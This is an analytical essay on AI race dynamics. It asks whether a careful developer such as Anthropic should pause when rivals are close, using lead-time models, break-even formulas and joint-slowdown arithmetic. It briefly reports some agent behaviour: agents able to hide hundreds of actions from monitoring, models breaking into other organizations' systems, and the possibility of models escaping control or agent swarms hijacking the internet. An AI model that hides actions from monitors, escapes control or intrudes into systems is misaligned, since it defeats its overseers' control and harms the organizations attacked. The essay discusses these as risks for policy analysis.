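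Commercial motives add to the doubt. In September, Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the current readings of Amodei's first essay, though he took Amodei at his word. Anthropic went public on November 19 and announced the delay 11 days later. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, WSOC-TV reported. A single day's price can move for many reasons, and the rise doesn't show that the delay did Anthropic no harm. But the shares would more likely have fallen if investors had expected Anthropic to lose its position by waiting six weeks, and a slowdown is weaker evidence of sincerity when the developer appears to give up little.

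thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took a middle position on the company's record. Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances force its hand in ways that are not obvious. This matters for reading the cases as tests. A company that slows down by choice, while it could have carried on, shows what a unilateral slowdown does. One that had to stop anyway shows only what its misfortune did.

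Anthropic's own reports cannot settle the matter. Amodei conceded in his September essay that although they run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cited this admission as an argument for outside evaluators who work inside the company with nearly the access of an employee. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

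Such evaluators could easily confirm whether a large pretraining run is under way, because it occupies many chips for weeks. They could also check old plans and chip reservations to see whether a November start had been realistic. They would find it harder to establish what Anthropic would have done if it had not decided to delay. thezvi added that companies were not giving evaluators all the access they had promised, because full access would expose trade secrets.

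It is unclear whether OpenAI had fixed the problems when it resumed training after its pauses. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) listed OpenAI's quick return to training after partial repairs among the decisions for which its controlling nonprofit must answer. In October, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

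## What a careful developer's lead is worth when rivals are close

A developer that reaches a dangerous capability first can work on safety until a rival catches up. Until then, it also decides who can use the capability, and it may have more influence with other companies and governments. Close rivals reduce the time for safety work more than they reduce the leader's influence. Some risks from AI hardly depend on who leads.

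### Time before a rival arrives

A leader that wants to finish a three-month safety project and still be first needs a three-month lead. If developers' positions are spread uniformly over six months, the leader has that lead in 25 percent of cases with two developers, 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. If their positions follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three months, the chance is 37 percent for any number of developers.

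Extra staff help only with work that people can divide among themselves. A trial that spends two months following how customers use a model takes two months whether ten people run it or a hundred.

Some safety work stays useful after the leader is overtaken. If the leader publishes a way of detecting deception in AI models, the company that overtakes it can use the method too. But safeguards on the leader's own products don't protect anyone from a rival's model.

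A developer can still control who first uses a capability after losing its lead. While Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models from the public, its cyber defense partners could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Their head start depended on how soon someone would offer such a tool without restrictions. OpenAI soon matched the models' general ability, but the open-weight GLM-5.3 did not come close to them in cyberattacks until months later. A close rival shortens the defenders' head start only if it is less strict about who may use its model.

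Refusing customers works less well when rivals are close. Constantin reported that in October Amodei defended several decisions, including turning away firms under Chinese control. If another developer is only weeks behind and accepts such firms, they lose little by using its models instead.

### Saving a lead for later

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who studies AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2023 that a careful leader should save its lead for "crunch time," the period just before what he called critical systems arrive. These are systems that could cause an existential catastrophe if their aims were wrong. He reasoned that extra time for safety is more useful in this period because models are then close to critical systems.

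He thought that if a careful leader slowed down alone before crunch time, it would delay dangerous AI only slightly. Less careful companies would then build the critical systems, and the slowed developer could no longer lengthen crunch time by slowing down later. He even opposed an early slowdown by all the leading companies together, because it would use up their lead over everyone else. He thought it would be excellent for them to slow down together during crunch time.

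His argument works only if a lead lasts, as he acknowledged. Suppose rivals close 5 percent of any extra gap each month by imitation. A developer that saves one month of lead today will have 29 percent of it left after two years, so saving it is worthwhile only if a month of safety work will then be more than 3.4 times as valuable as a month now. If rivals close 10 percent a month, 8 percent is left, and the later month must be more than 12 times as valuable. The gap probably closes faster with more developers near the frontier, since each has more competitors to learn from.

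Later months may be worth that much more. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

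Stein-Perlman expected to recognize crunch time about a year in advance from nearly dangerous capabilities. Such signs appeared in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If crunch time is that close, Stein-Perlman's reasoning favors starting to spend the lead.

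Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy also makes pausing depend on a lead. The company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. If "significant" means six months, probably no developer has had such a lead since GPT-4. The rationale is that a developer with a long lead can pause without handing that lead to a competitor. But the condition also makes the policy restrain Anthropic less as the field becomes more crowded, even though its models are no safer. The six-week delay in November was more than the policy required, unless Anthropic believed it was well ahead.

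### Influence from second place

In November, Amodei described how one company's practices spread through recruitment. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He added that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

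thezvi liked this mechanism but suspected that some candidates mention a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which gives other companies a false idea of its importance. He also objected to Anthropic's way of combining this influence with a race to build ever more capable AI, since a company can set an example from second or joint first place. Recruits do have to want to work there, and many would avoid a company two years behind the frontier. A company two months behind could probably still compete for them.

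The response to Amodei's September essay supports this. According to Alberto, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed his proposal soon after he published it, and OpenAI promised, as Anthropic had, to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic had been level with OpenAI in Epoch's June scores, so it did not need a clear lead to get this response.

It had much less influence on governments. Alberto reported that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins," and that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook." Both men were thinking of competition between countries, so a few more months' lead for Anthropic over OpenAI would hardly have changed their answers.

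### What one developer's lead does to the risk

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods by how individual contributions combine. If several anti-missile batteries fire at one missile headed for a city, the city's safety depends on the best shot. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds a stretch of the sea wall, the island's safety depends on the lowest stretch. In other cases the contributions add up.

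Risks from AI differ in a similar way, except that the first developer to reach a capability may be better than its rivals only in speed.

| What sets the risk | Example | What a careful developer changes by leading |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer to reach a capability | An AI system gains lasting control before anyone can build another to stop it | The size of the risk |
| The least careful developer to reach it | Anyone can download a model that helps to make a biological weapon | The time others have to prepare |
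| All use of all models | Models give people harmful health advice | Little, except through its share of use |

If the first developer determines the outcome, a careful developer's lead matters as much as the argument against slowing down unilaterally assumes. Suppose a careful developer would have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and any other developer a 20 percent chance. If the careful developer loses the lead just before the decisive moment, the risk rises by 15 percentage points, however many rivals there are.

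Long before that moment, nobody knows which developer will be first. If each is equally likely to be, the risk is 12.5 percent with two developers, 16.3 percent with four and 18.1 percent with eight. Removing the careful developer raises the risk to 20 percent in each case, an increase of 7.5 percentage points with two developers but only 1.9 with eight.

If the least careful developer sets the risk, a careful one cannot reduce it just by leading. Suppose each developer's care is a random number between 0 and 100. The lowest score averages 33 with two developers, 20 with four and 11 with eight. A developer that raises its own score to 100 doesn't change the lowest score unless its own was the lowest. A careful developer's lead can still give others time to patch software or stockpile vaccines before the least careful developer catches up. The useful lead is therefore the one over the least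 careful developer, which may be much longer than the lead over the nearest rival.

When every developer can cause a disaster separately, each adds to the total. If each does so independently with chance p, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 5 percent, this gives 19 percent for four developers and 34 percent for eight. Making one of them perfectly safe lowers these figures to 14 and 30 percent, improvements of 4.3 and 3.5 points, so one developer's care helps almost as much among eight developers as among four. The improvement is the same whether that developer is first or fifth. A risky developer that stops has the same effect as one that becomes perfectly safe, as long as the others become no riskier.

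The formula treats disasters as independent, but developers that use the same training methods may fail for the same reason. If they all fail together or not at all, the total risk is 5 percent for any N. The formula also leaves out interactions between developers, which could make eight risky developers more dangerous than it implies.

For everyday harms, market share matters more than the lead. Suppose a careful developer has 30 percent of all users and causes half as much harm per user as the others. If it loses all its customers to them, total harm rises by 18 percent. Delaying its next model causes no such increase if it keeps its customers.

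### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers can increase the risk even if all of them are equally careful and mean well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several parties can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights. Each party makes its own imperfect estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if it expects more good. Because only one party needs to act, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

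Suppose publishing the weights would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the error in each developer's estimate. Each developer then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging that publication would do good. The chance that at least one publishes is 16 percent with one developer, 50 percent with four and 75 percent with eight. If one careful developer decides never to publish, the chance falls only to 40 percent in the group of four and 70 percent in the group of eight.

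Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position give less weight to their own judgment and more to the group's. In the example, four developers could bring the chance back down to 16 percent if each published only when its estimate was at least 0.7 standard deviations above zero. With eight developers, the threshold would have to be 1.0. This works only if every developer applies the stricter standard, and a reckless developer won't apply it.

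Real developers' errors are not fully independent, because companies read the same research and often share outside testers. This overlap weakens the curse, but if the shared research is wrong, the companies may all make the same mistake.

### When "others have it anyway" is true

A company may argue that its own safeguards make little difference if a competitor has the same dangerous capability. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks for their most capable models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), reports that at least six of them judged risk partly by comparison with competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

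OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a model with similarly dangerous abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

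Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, on the ground that the company itself would add little to the risk. If it used the clause, it would also urge the US government to act. Its original 2023 policy allowed such a step only in an extreme emergency and after consulting the authorities. At Meta, by contrast, a model reached the critical threshold only if a threat could not materialize without that particular model.

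The brief gives three conditions under which one company could drop its safeguards without making misuse more likely. Criminals must know that a rival's model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubted that any of these would hold. A terrorist might know only the most famous model, or might be unable to run an open-weight one. Two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone.

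For other risks, "others have it anyway" is an even weaker excuse, because each additional model adds to the risk. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a second one with the same fault reaches more people. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, a second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes. Williams and colleagues also warned that escaped models might exchange code and strategies. The excuse is therefore reasonable only where the least careful developer determines the risk, and even there only under the three conditions.

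Companies also find it hard to tell whether a rival meets the description. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was unsure whether the model had crossed a threshold, and it knows less about competitors' models. Some safeguards are secret or otherwise invisible from outside. A company under commercial pressure may also tend to underrate its rivals' precautions.

More rivals make it more likely that such a clause will apply. If each rival has an independent 20 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 20 percent with one rival, 49 percent with three and 79 percent with seven. Mistakenly believing that a rival had done so would have the same effect.

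Small concessions also add up. If eight developers each let their chance of causing a disaster rise from 5 to 5.5 percent, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster rises from 33.7 to 36.4 percent. Williams and colleagues noted that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

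### When a small lead compounds

A two-month lead may be a much larger advantage if AI does most of the research that produces better AI. Researchers call this "recursive self-improvement" and call the rapid growth that might result an "intelligence explosion".

Suppose each developer's pace depends only on how capable its own AI is, by the same rule for all. A follower two months behind then reaches each level of capability two months after the leader, so its lag in months never changes. But the gap in capability grows, because the leader makes more progress each month. The table shows how fast it grows if a developer's pace doubles each time it makes as much progress as a year at the original pace would bring.

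| Leader's pace, as a multiple of the original | Lag in months | Gap in months of progress at the original pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 11 |
| 16 | 2 | 18 |

Epoch AI measured progress of 15 points a year on its index before the latest acceleration. At that rate, 18 months of progress is about 23 points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A leader in that position might do things in two months that no rival could stop, whether one or eight were close behind. The number of rivals would still affect who came first, but not how much coming first mattered.

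The lag could also grow. A leader whose AI earns more can buy more chips, and if it keeps its best models for its own research, rivals have to use weaker ones for theirs. But spillovers or stolen weights could help rivals keep up.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the same possibility for countries. They think an intelligence explosion could give one state a decisive advantage, perhaps by letting it find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligent AI were behind them, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

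Rendall and colleagues oppose racing for such an advantage, partly because the winner might lose control of its own AI. A careful leader's advantage is worth having only if the leader can control what it has built. If nobody knows how to control the system, replacing a careless leader with a careful one helps only if the careful one is willing to stop.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

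The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their findings. The researchers had access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that the pace had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

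METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

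Earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun, because Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that could not continue. METR's figures weaken this doubt because they cover several later models and rule out faster growth in computation as the explanation.

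Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a separate calculation, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several economic models and found in all of them that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

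Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, their twelvefold gain had only about doubled the company's pace. Something other than staff time, perhaps computing power for experiments, may therefore be limiting progress, which would slow an intelligence explosion.

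METR looked for such limits in algorithms, computing and data, and found no significant ones for the next 12 months. But its view changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the result. Infobae also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further if AI takes over more kinds of research.

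Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. If so, rivals could copy at least part of what made Anthropic faster, and its advantage would depend on keeping those details secret.

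People at Anthropic still direct the research. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. thezvi thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he said the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. He also quoted Todd's newer projection, based on Anthropic's data on automation, that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

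A doubling of Anthropic's pace does not show that its lead is compounding. If its rivals have sped up as much, each month of its lead represents twice as much progress, but the number of months has not increased. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. The rankings of late 2026 also show no developer pulling away. Google took first place on a major index in the autumn, and Anthropic took it back in November.

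Released models may give the wrong impression, however. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models that METR examined between July and October, as The Indian Express reported, and OpenAI and Google may have similar models. To find out whether any company's lead is growing, evaluators would need to compare unreleased models from all three.

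## Whether the two effects cancel

A slowdown by a careful leader reduces risk by delaying the frontier, but it may also increase risk by letting a less careful rival take the lead. To compare the two effects, let C be the number of months of delay that would offset such a handover. If each month of delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point and a handover raises it by one point, C is two.

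A leader that stops for d months then does more good than harm if

E[min(d, lead)] > P(lead < d) · C

The left side is the average delay of the frontier. P(lead < d) is the chance that the stop outlasts the lead, so that a rival takes over. Dividing the delay by that chance gives the break-even cost:

C* = E[min(d, lead)] / P(lead < d)

Slowing is worthwhile if a handover costs less than C* months.

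A commenter on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated a similar rule. A company should stop if catastrophe is almost certain, since stopping cannot make things worse, and race if there is no danger. In between, it should race only if its safety advantage over competitors outweighs the speed it adds to the whole industry.

C can change over time. In a July 2025 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that a withdrawal by everyone worried about AI would have slowed the field more ten or twenty years ago than it would now. But each month gained would have been worth less, because people were doing little with the time. If a month of delay is now worth more and a handover does the same harm as before, C has fallen. But a handover probably does more harm now, because AI is more powerful.

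C also depends on how careful the leader remains while it tries to stay ahead. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that caution can change, and that a developer moving as fast as it can to keep up with a reckless rival is no longer cautious. In the earlier example, a careful leader had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival had a 20 percent chance. If the leader took less care in order to stay first, its chance might rise to 12 percent, and losing the lead would then add 8 points of risk instead of 15.

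If the leader is less careful than its likely successor, C is negative, and slowing the leader helps however many rivals it has. A government might conclude this about a company, though the company itself probably would not.

### What more rivals do to the break-even

The table gives the break-even if the leader stops for a month and a half. It uses the two distributions from the earlier calculations, an exponential distribution with a mean of three months and a uniform distribution over six months. The figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured C or knows how developers' positions are distributed.

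| | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: average delay (months) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Exponential: chance of a handover | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Exponential: break-even cost (months) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Uniform: average delay (months) | 1.16 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Uniform: chance of a handover | 44% | 68% | 90% |
| Uniform: break-even cost (months) | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

If a handover always means a loss of two months, the leader of an exponential field should slow down however many rivals it has. The leader of a uniform field should slow down with one rival but not with three or seven. More rivals weaken the case for slowing in a uniform field because the leader gains less delay and is more likely to lose first place.

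But the harm from a handover may fall as the field grows, since a careful developer among N equals has only a 1/N chance of being in the lead at the decisive moment. Suppose C equals K/N, where K is the harm from losing the lead at that moment. In the uniform field, slowing is worthwhile if K is below 5.3 months with two developers, 5.4 with four and 5.5 with eight.

The limit hardly changes when the number of developers goes from two to eight. The delay roughly halves because the runner-up is closer, and the expected harm from a handover also roughly halves. This lowers the stakes of the decision without changing which choice is better.

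In the exponential field, adding rivals does not shorten the delay but does reduce the harm from slowing, so slowing becomes more attractive. The limit on K rises from 6 months with two developers to 12 with four and 24 with eight. Having more developers can therefore weaken the case for slowing one, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the developers are spread out and how harmful a handover is.

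In the earlier example, losing the lead at the decisive moment adds 15 points of risk, which gives a sense of how large K might be. In the uniform field, slowing then reduces risk on balance only if each month of delay itself removes about 2.8 points. That is implausibly high, because a year at that rate would remove more than the entire risk.

However, that calculation treats a handover as if the developer had left the race. A developer that stops for six weeks falls at most six weeks behind and keeps most of its chance of being first later. If it loses only a fifth of that chance, the required benefit falls to about 0.6 points a month, or 7 points a year. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which is compatible with a benefit of that size, but he gave no number.

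### How long to stop

The break-even value depends little on the length of the stop. In the exponential field, it is three months for a stop of any length, because a longer stop raises the average delay and the chance of a handover in the same proportion. In the uniform field with four developers, it falls from 1.5 months for a very short stop to 1.2 months for a permanent one.

The best length for a stop can still vary a great deal. Each extra day delays the frontier by a day if no rival has caught up yet, but it also risks letting one catch up. In the uniform field, the chance of being overtaken rises as the stop goes on, and the best length is 6 − N·C months. If a handover does as much harm as a month of delay does good (C = 1), the leader should stop for four months with two developers, two months with four, and not at all with eight.

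A leader that knows exactly how long its lead is can do better. If it pauses for slightly less time than that, it delays the frontier by almost the whole lead and stays first. In practice, a company cannot wait until a rival is about to catch up, because its own next model may take months to train.

The effect of a pause by OpenAI in June 2026 would have depended heavily on which of the two estimates of its lead was right. If the calendar figure of 1.8 months was right, OpenAI could have stopped for a month and a half without losing the lead. If the benchmark figure of 0.2 months was right, the same stop would have delayed the frontier by about six days and given another developer the lead, which would have been worthwhile only if the benefit of the delay outweighed the harm of the handover.

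The formula assigns no loss to a lead that shrinks without disappearing, though the developer might have made better use of the lost time later. This omission makes slowing look somewhat better than it is, especially for a leader that expects its lead to last.

### Claims that are hard to hold together

A company might say that its pause would change nothing because many rivals are close behind, and also that its lead is decisive. The first claim implies that leads are short, so the company would have to explain why a lead of a few weeks matters so much.

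Karnofsky's position comes close to this combination. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down," because plenty of others want to win and would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but he thought this withdrawal would do more harm than good.

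Karnofsky's view is consistent because he assumes that a company can have influence without leading. It can make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to adopt and publish evidence of how powerful models behave, which can help even if no competitor changes anything. He thinks a company is much better placed to do this work if it has the most powerful or most popular models, but a company in second or third place could still do much of it.

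This premise supports staying in the race, but it is only a weak reason against a short delay. A company that pauses for six weeks still has powerful models to study and customers to learn from. The harm Karnofsky fears comes mostly from careful people leaving the frontier altogether. A delay followed by a return to full speed has much less effect on who works there.

Wiblin objected that the worst frontier system might determine the outcome, however many companies copied Anthropic's methods. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins, much as police generally keep criminals in check despite being more constrained. He pictured the three most successful companies taking moderate precautions and hoped the less careful ones would be behind them, because "if they're not, then we do have a problem." Wiblin answered that attackers might have the advantage with biological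 weapons, and that recklessness might help a company get ahead.

In Karnofsky's picture, it matters that a careful company leads, but not much which one, so little harm results when the lead passes from one careful company to another. If the leader has four equally likely successors and only one is careless, the expected harm from losing the lead is about a quarter of what it would be if all four were careless. Adding careful companies to the field therefore lowers the expected harm, while adding careless ones raises it.

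The two claims would also be consistent if a lead compounds, but a compounding lead is decisive only once AI greatly speeds up AI research. A company that used this argument against every pause before that point would have to show that it would not regain a lead lost now by then.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that the leader in a race is to a significant degree "the most credible party to offer or advocate a draw," whereas a company that pauses alone may look deluded and encourage its rivals. This gives even a short lead some additional value, since governments may take a request for regulation more seriously from a company that is winning. The leader can make that request before it slows down, but its credibility may fade if a rival overtakes it during the negotiations.

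Some critics of AI companies have the opposite problem, because they claim both that one company greatly speeds up the race and that it makes no difference which company leads. If the field would be much slower without that company, its rivals must be poor substitutes for it in research. It would then be a coincidence if they were perfect substitutes in everything that affects safety.

Discussion of *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, includes the argument that the leader's identity hardly matters. According to this argument, if a sufficiently smart AI can solve alignment, any leader will use one, because even a bad company does not want to lose control of its system. If alignment is really hard, "it doesn't matter whether Anthropic or someone else pushes us over the cliff."

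The argument leaves out the intermediate cases, where a company that takes its time would succeed and one that hurries would fail. In those cases, who leads can matter a great deal, and extra time is most likely to help. The argument also relies on the assumption that every leader understands the danger well enough to act in its own interest.

Strong competitive pressure would make the critics' two claims compatible. Two companies may be equally careful and capable, yet each may work faster because the other is close. Removing either one would slow the other, and it would not matter which one remained. The critic who argued with Karnofsky in 2023 relied on this kind of pressure. But in Lee and Wilde's model the effect is large with two or three firms and almost gone with eight, so it cannot support the same claims about a field with many developers.

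### Three fields compared

The next table applies the break-even to three fields in which the leader stops for a month and a half. In the first, the leader is one month ahead of its only close rival, and everyone else is at least ten months behind. In the second, five developers are spread uniformly over three months. In the third, the leader is a year ahead. Rivals keep their pace throughout.

| Field | Average delay (months) | Chance of a handover | Break-even cost (months) |
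|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers far ahead of the rest | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Five developers within three months | 0.5 | 97% | 0.5 |
| One leader a year ahead | 1.5 | 0% | No limit |

When two developers are far ahead of the rest, the result depends almost entirely on the leader's one close rival. If the rival is as careful as the leader, the handover does almost no harm, and the world gains a month. If it is reckless, it will take first place, and only the company that stopped will be close enough to check it. The rival might also hurry less without its only serious competitor. If it worked a third more slowly, it would only just catch up by the end of the stop, and the frontier would be delayed by the full month and a half. A slowdown that large is unlikely within six weeks.

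OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly in this position in June 2026, with Google five months behind. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* proposed that Anthropic stop capabilities work for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this and ask other companies to join. According to the post, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could expect strong pressure to follow, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies could not catch up significantly in that time.

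The June scores support the second expectation. If nobody had followed, Anthropic would have ended the three months 3.2 months behind OpenAI but still 1.8 months ahead of Google, so it would not have become irrelevant. OpenAI was already slightly ahead on those scores, so the pause would have lengthened its lead without changing the leader or delaying the frontier. Whether that would have been dangerous depends on how OpenAI compares with Anthropic. Later that summer, both companies' models broke into other organizations' systems, and those incidents do not clearly favor either company.

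When five developers are within three months of one another, a six-week stop by the leader has little effect on the frontier in either direction. On average, the stop delays the frontier by about two weeks and puts the leader behind two or three rivals. If the handover does more harm than two weeks of delay does good, the stop is harmful on net by this measure, but the harm is limited if the rivals are similar to one another and the former leader remains close.

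In such a field, what the company does with the six weeks may matter more than the delay or the lost lead. If each of the five has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the one that stops uses the time to halve its own risk, the chance of at least one disaster falls by 2.0 percentage points, whether or not that company regains first place. This benefit depends on the stop producing the improvement and on the company keeping it while it hurries to catch up.

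A leader that is a year ahead of its rivals can stop for six weeks without any risk of being overtaken, whether it has one rival or eight. It could stop for six months and keep half its lead. The main argument against doing so is that it might need the time more later. If the leader is less careful than its rivals, slowing it delays the frontier and gives them a chance to catch up, so the two effects reinforce each other.

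In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises a delay in a case much like this. The promise applies once Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Roughly, such a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or would dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed until it had that argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The policy also allows Anthropic to pause in other circumstances.

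METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that the company may be close to meeting the capability condition. The condition about competitors is harder to meet, because a company cannot see its rivals' unreleased models, and a rival has little reason to reveal that it is far behind. Anthropic could therefore have a long lead without the clear evidence that would oblige it to slow down.

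## How the answer changes when several developers slow together

When many developers are near the frontier, stopping one of them has little effect because a rival soon reaches the level at which it stopped. If that rival has stopped too, the frontier doesn't advance until a developer further back passes them both. The effect of one slowdown therefore depends on how many other developers have already slowed.

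### What each participant adds

Take N developers whose positions follow an exponential distribution with a mean of μ months. If m of them, picked at random, stop for good and the rest keep their pace, the frontier falls behind its old path by an average of

μ(1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − m + 1))

months. The first term is the effect of a single stop. That stop leaves a field of N − 1, so the next one adds μ/(N − 1), and the denominator falls by one with each further participant. The table gives the results for eight developers, along with those for a uniform field and for the race to a single breakthrough.

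| Developers stopped, out of 8 | Delay, exponential with mean 3 months | Delay, uniform over 6 months | Increase in the expected wait for a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 months | 0.08 months | 14% |
| 2 | 0.8 months | 0.19 months | 33% |
| 4 | 1.9 months | 0.53 months | 100% |
| 7 | 5.2 months | 2.3 months | 700% |

In the exponential field, the first developer to stop adds 0.4 months of delay and the seventh adds 1.5 months. In the uniform field, the seventh adds 12 times as much as the first. If the eighth also stops, the frontier stops advancing until a developer resumes.

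The first developer to stop adds the least delay on its own, but it may lead others to stop too. If its example raised by 10 percentage points the chance that six more would follow, that would add an average of 0.5 months of delay, more than its own stop would.

The developers that join a real slowdown would not be a random sample of the field. Going by the benchmark scores, a permanent stop by OpenAI alone in June 2026 would have delayed the frontier by 0.2 months. If Anthropic had stopped too, the delay would have been 5.0 months, because Google DeepMind would then have led. Adding Google DeepMind would have brought the delay to 5.4 months, and adding Meta as well would have brought it to 6.5. Adding xAI would not have lengthened it further, because all four Chinese developers were ahead of xAI. These figures assume that the remaining developers keep their pace. Chinese developers that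 learn from American models would probably slow down, which would lengthen the delay.

A joint slowdown also makes a handover less likely. If all the participants slow by the same amount, their order does not change, and only an outsider can take first place. The break-even then depends on the group's lead over the best outsider. As a group, the five American developers led by 6.5 months in June. They could have paused for six weeks, delayed the frontier by the full six weeks and kept first place among themselves. A six-month pause would have left them only half a month ahead.

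### Why agreement gets harder

A pause of d months delays the frontier by the full d months if every developer within d months of the frontier joins it. Based on the June counts, that would have required agreement from two companies for a six-week pause, four for a six-month pause and nine for a year-long pause. Four of the nine were Chinese.

A joint slowdown is harder to agree on when more developers must join. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 81 percent with two developers, 66 percent with four and 43 percent with eight. Compliance also takes more work to check, because eight developers that all watch one another form 28 pairs, compared with one pair for two developers. A common inspector would need to make only eight inspections, if everyone trusted the inspector.

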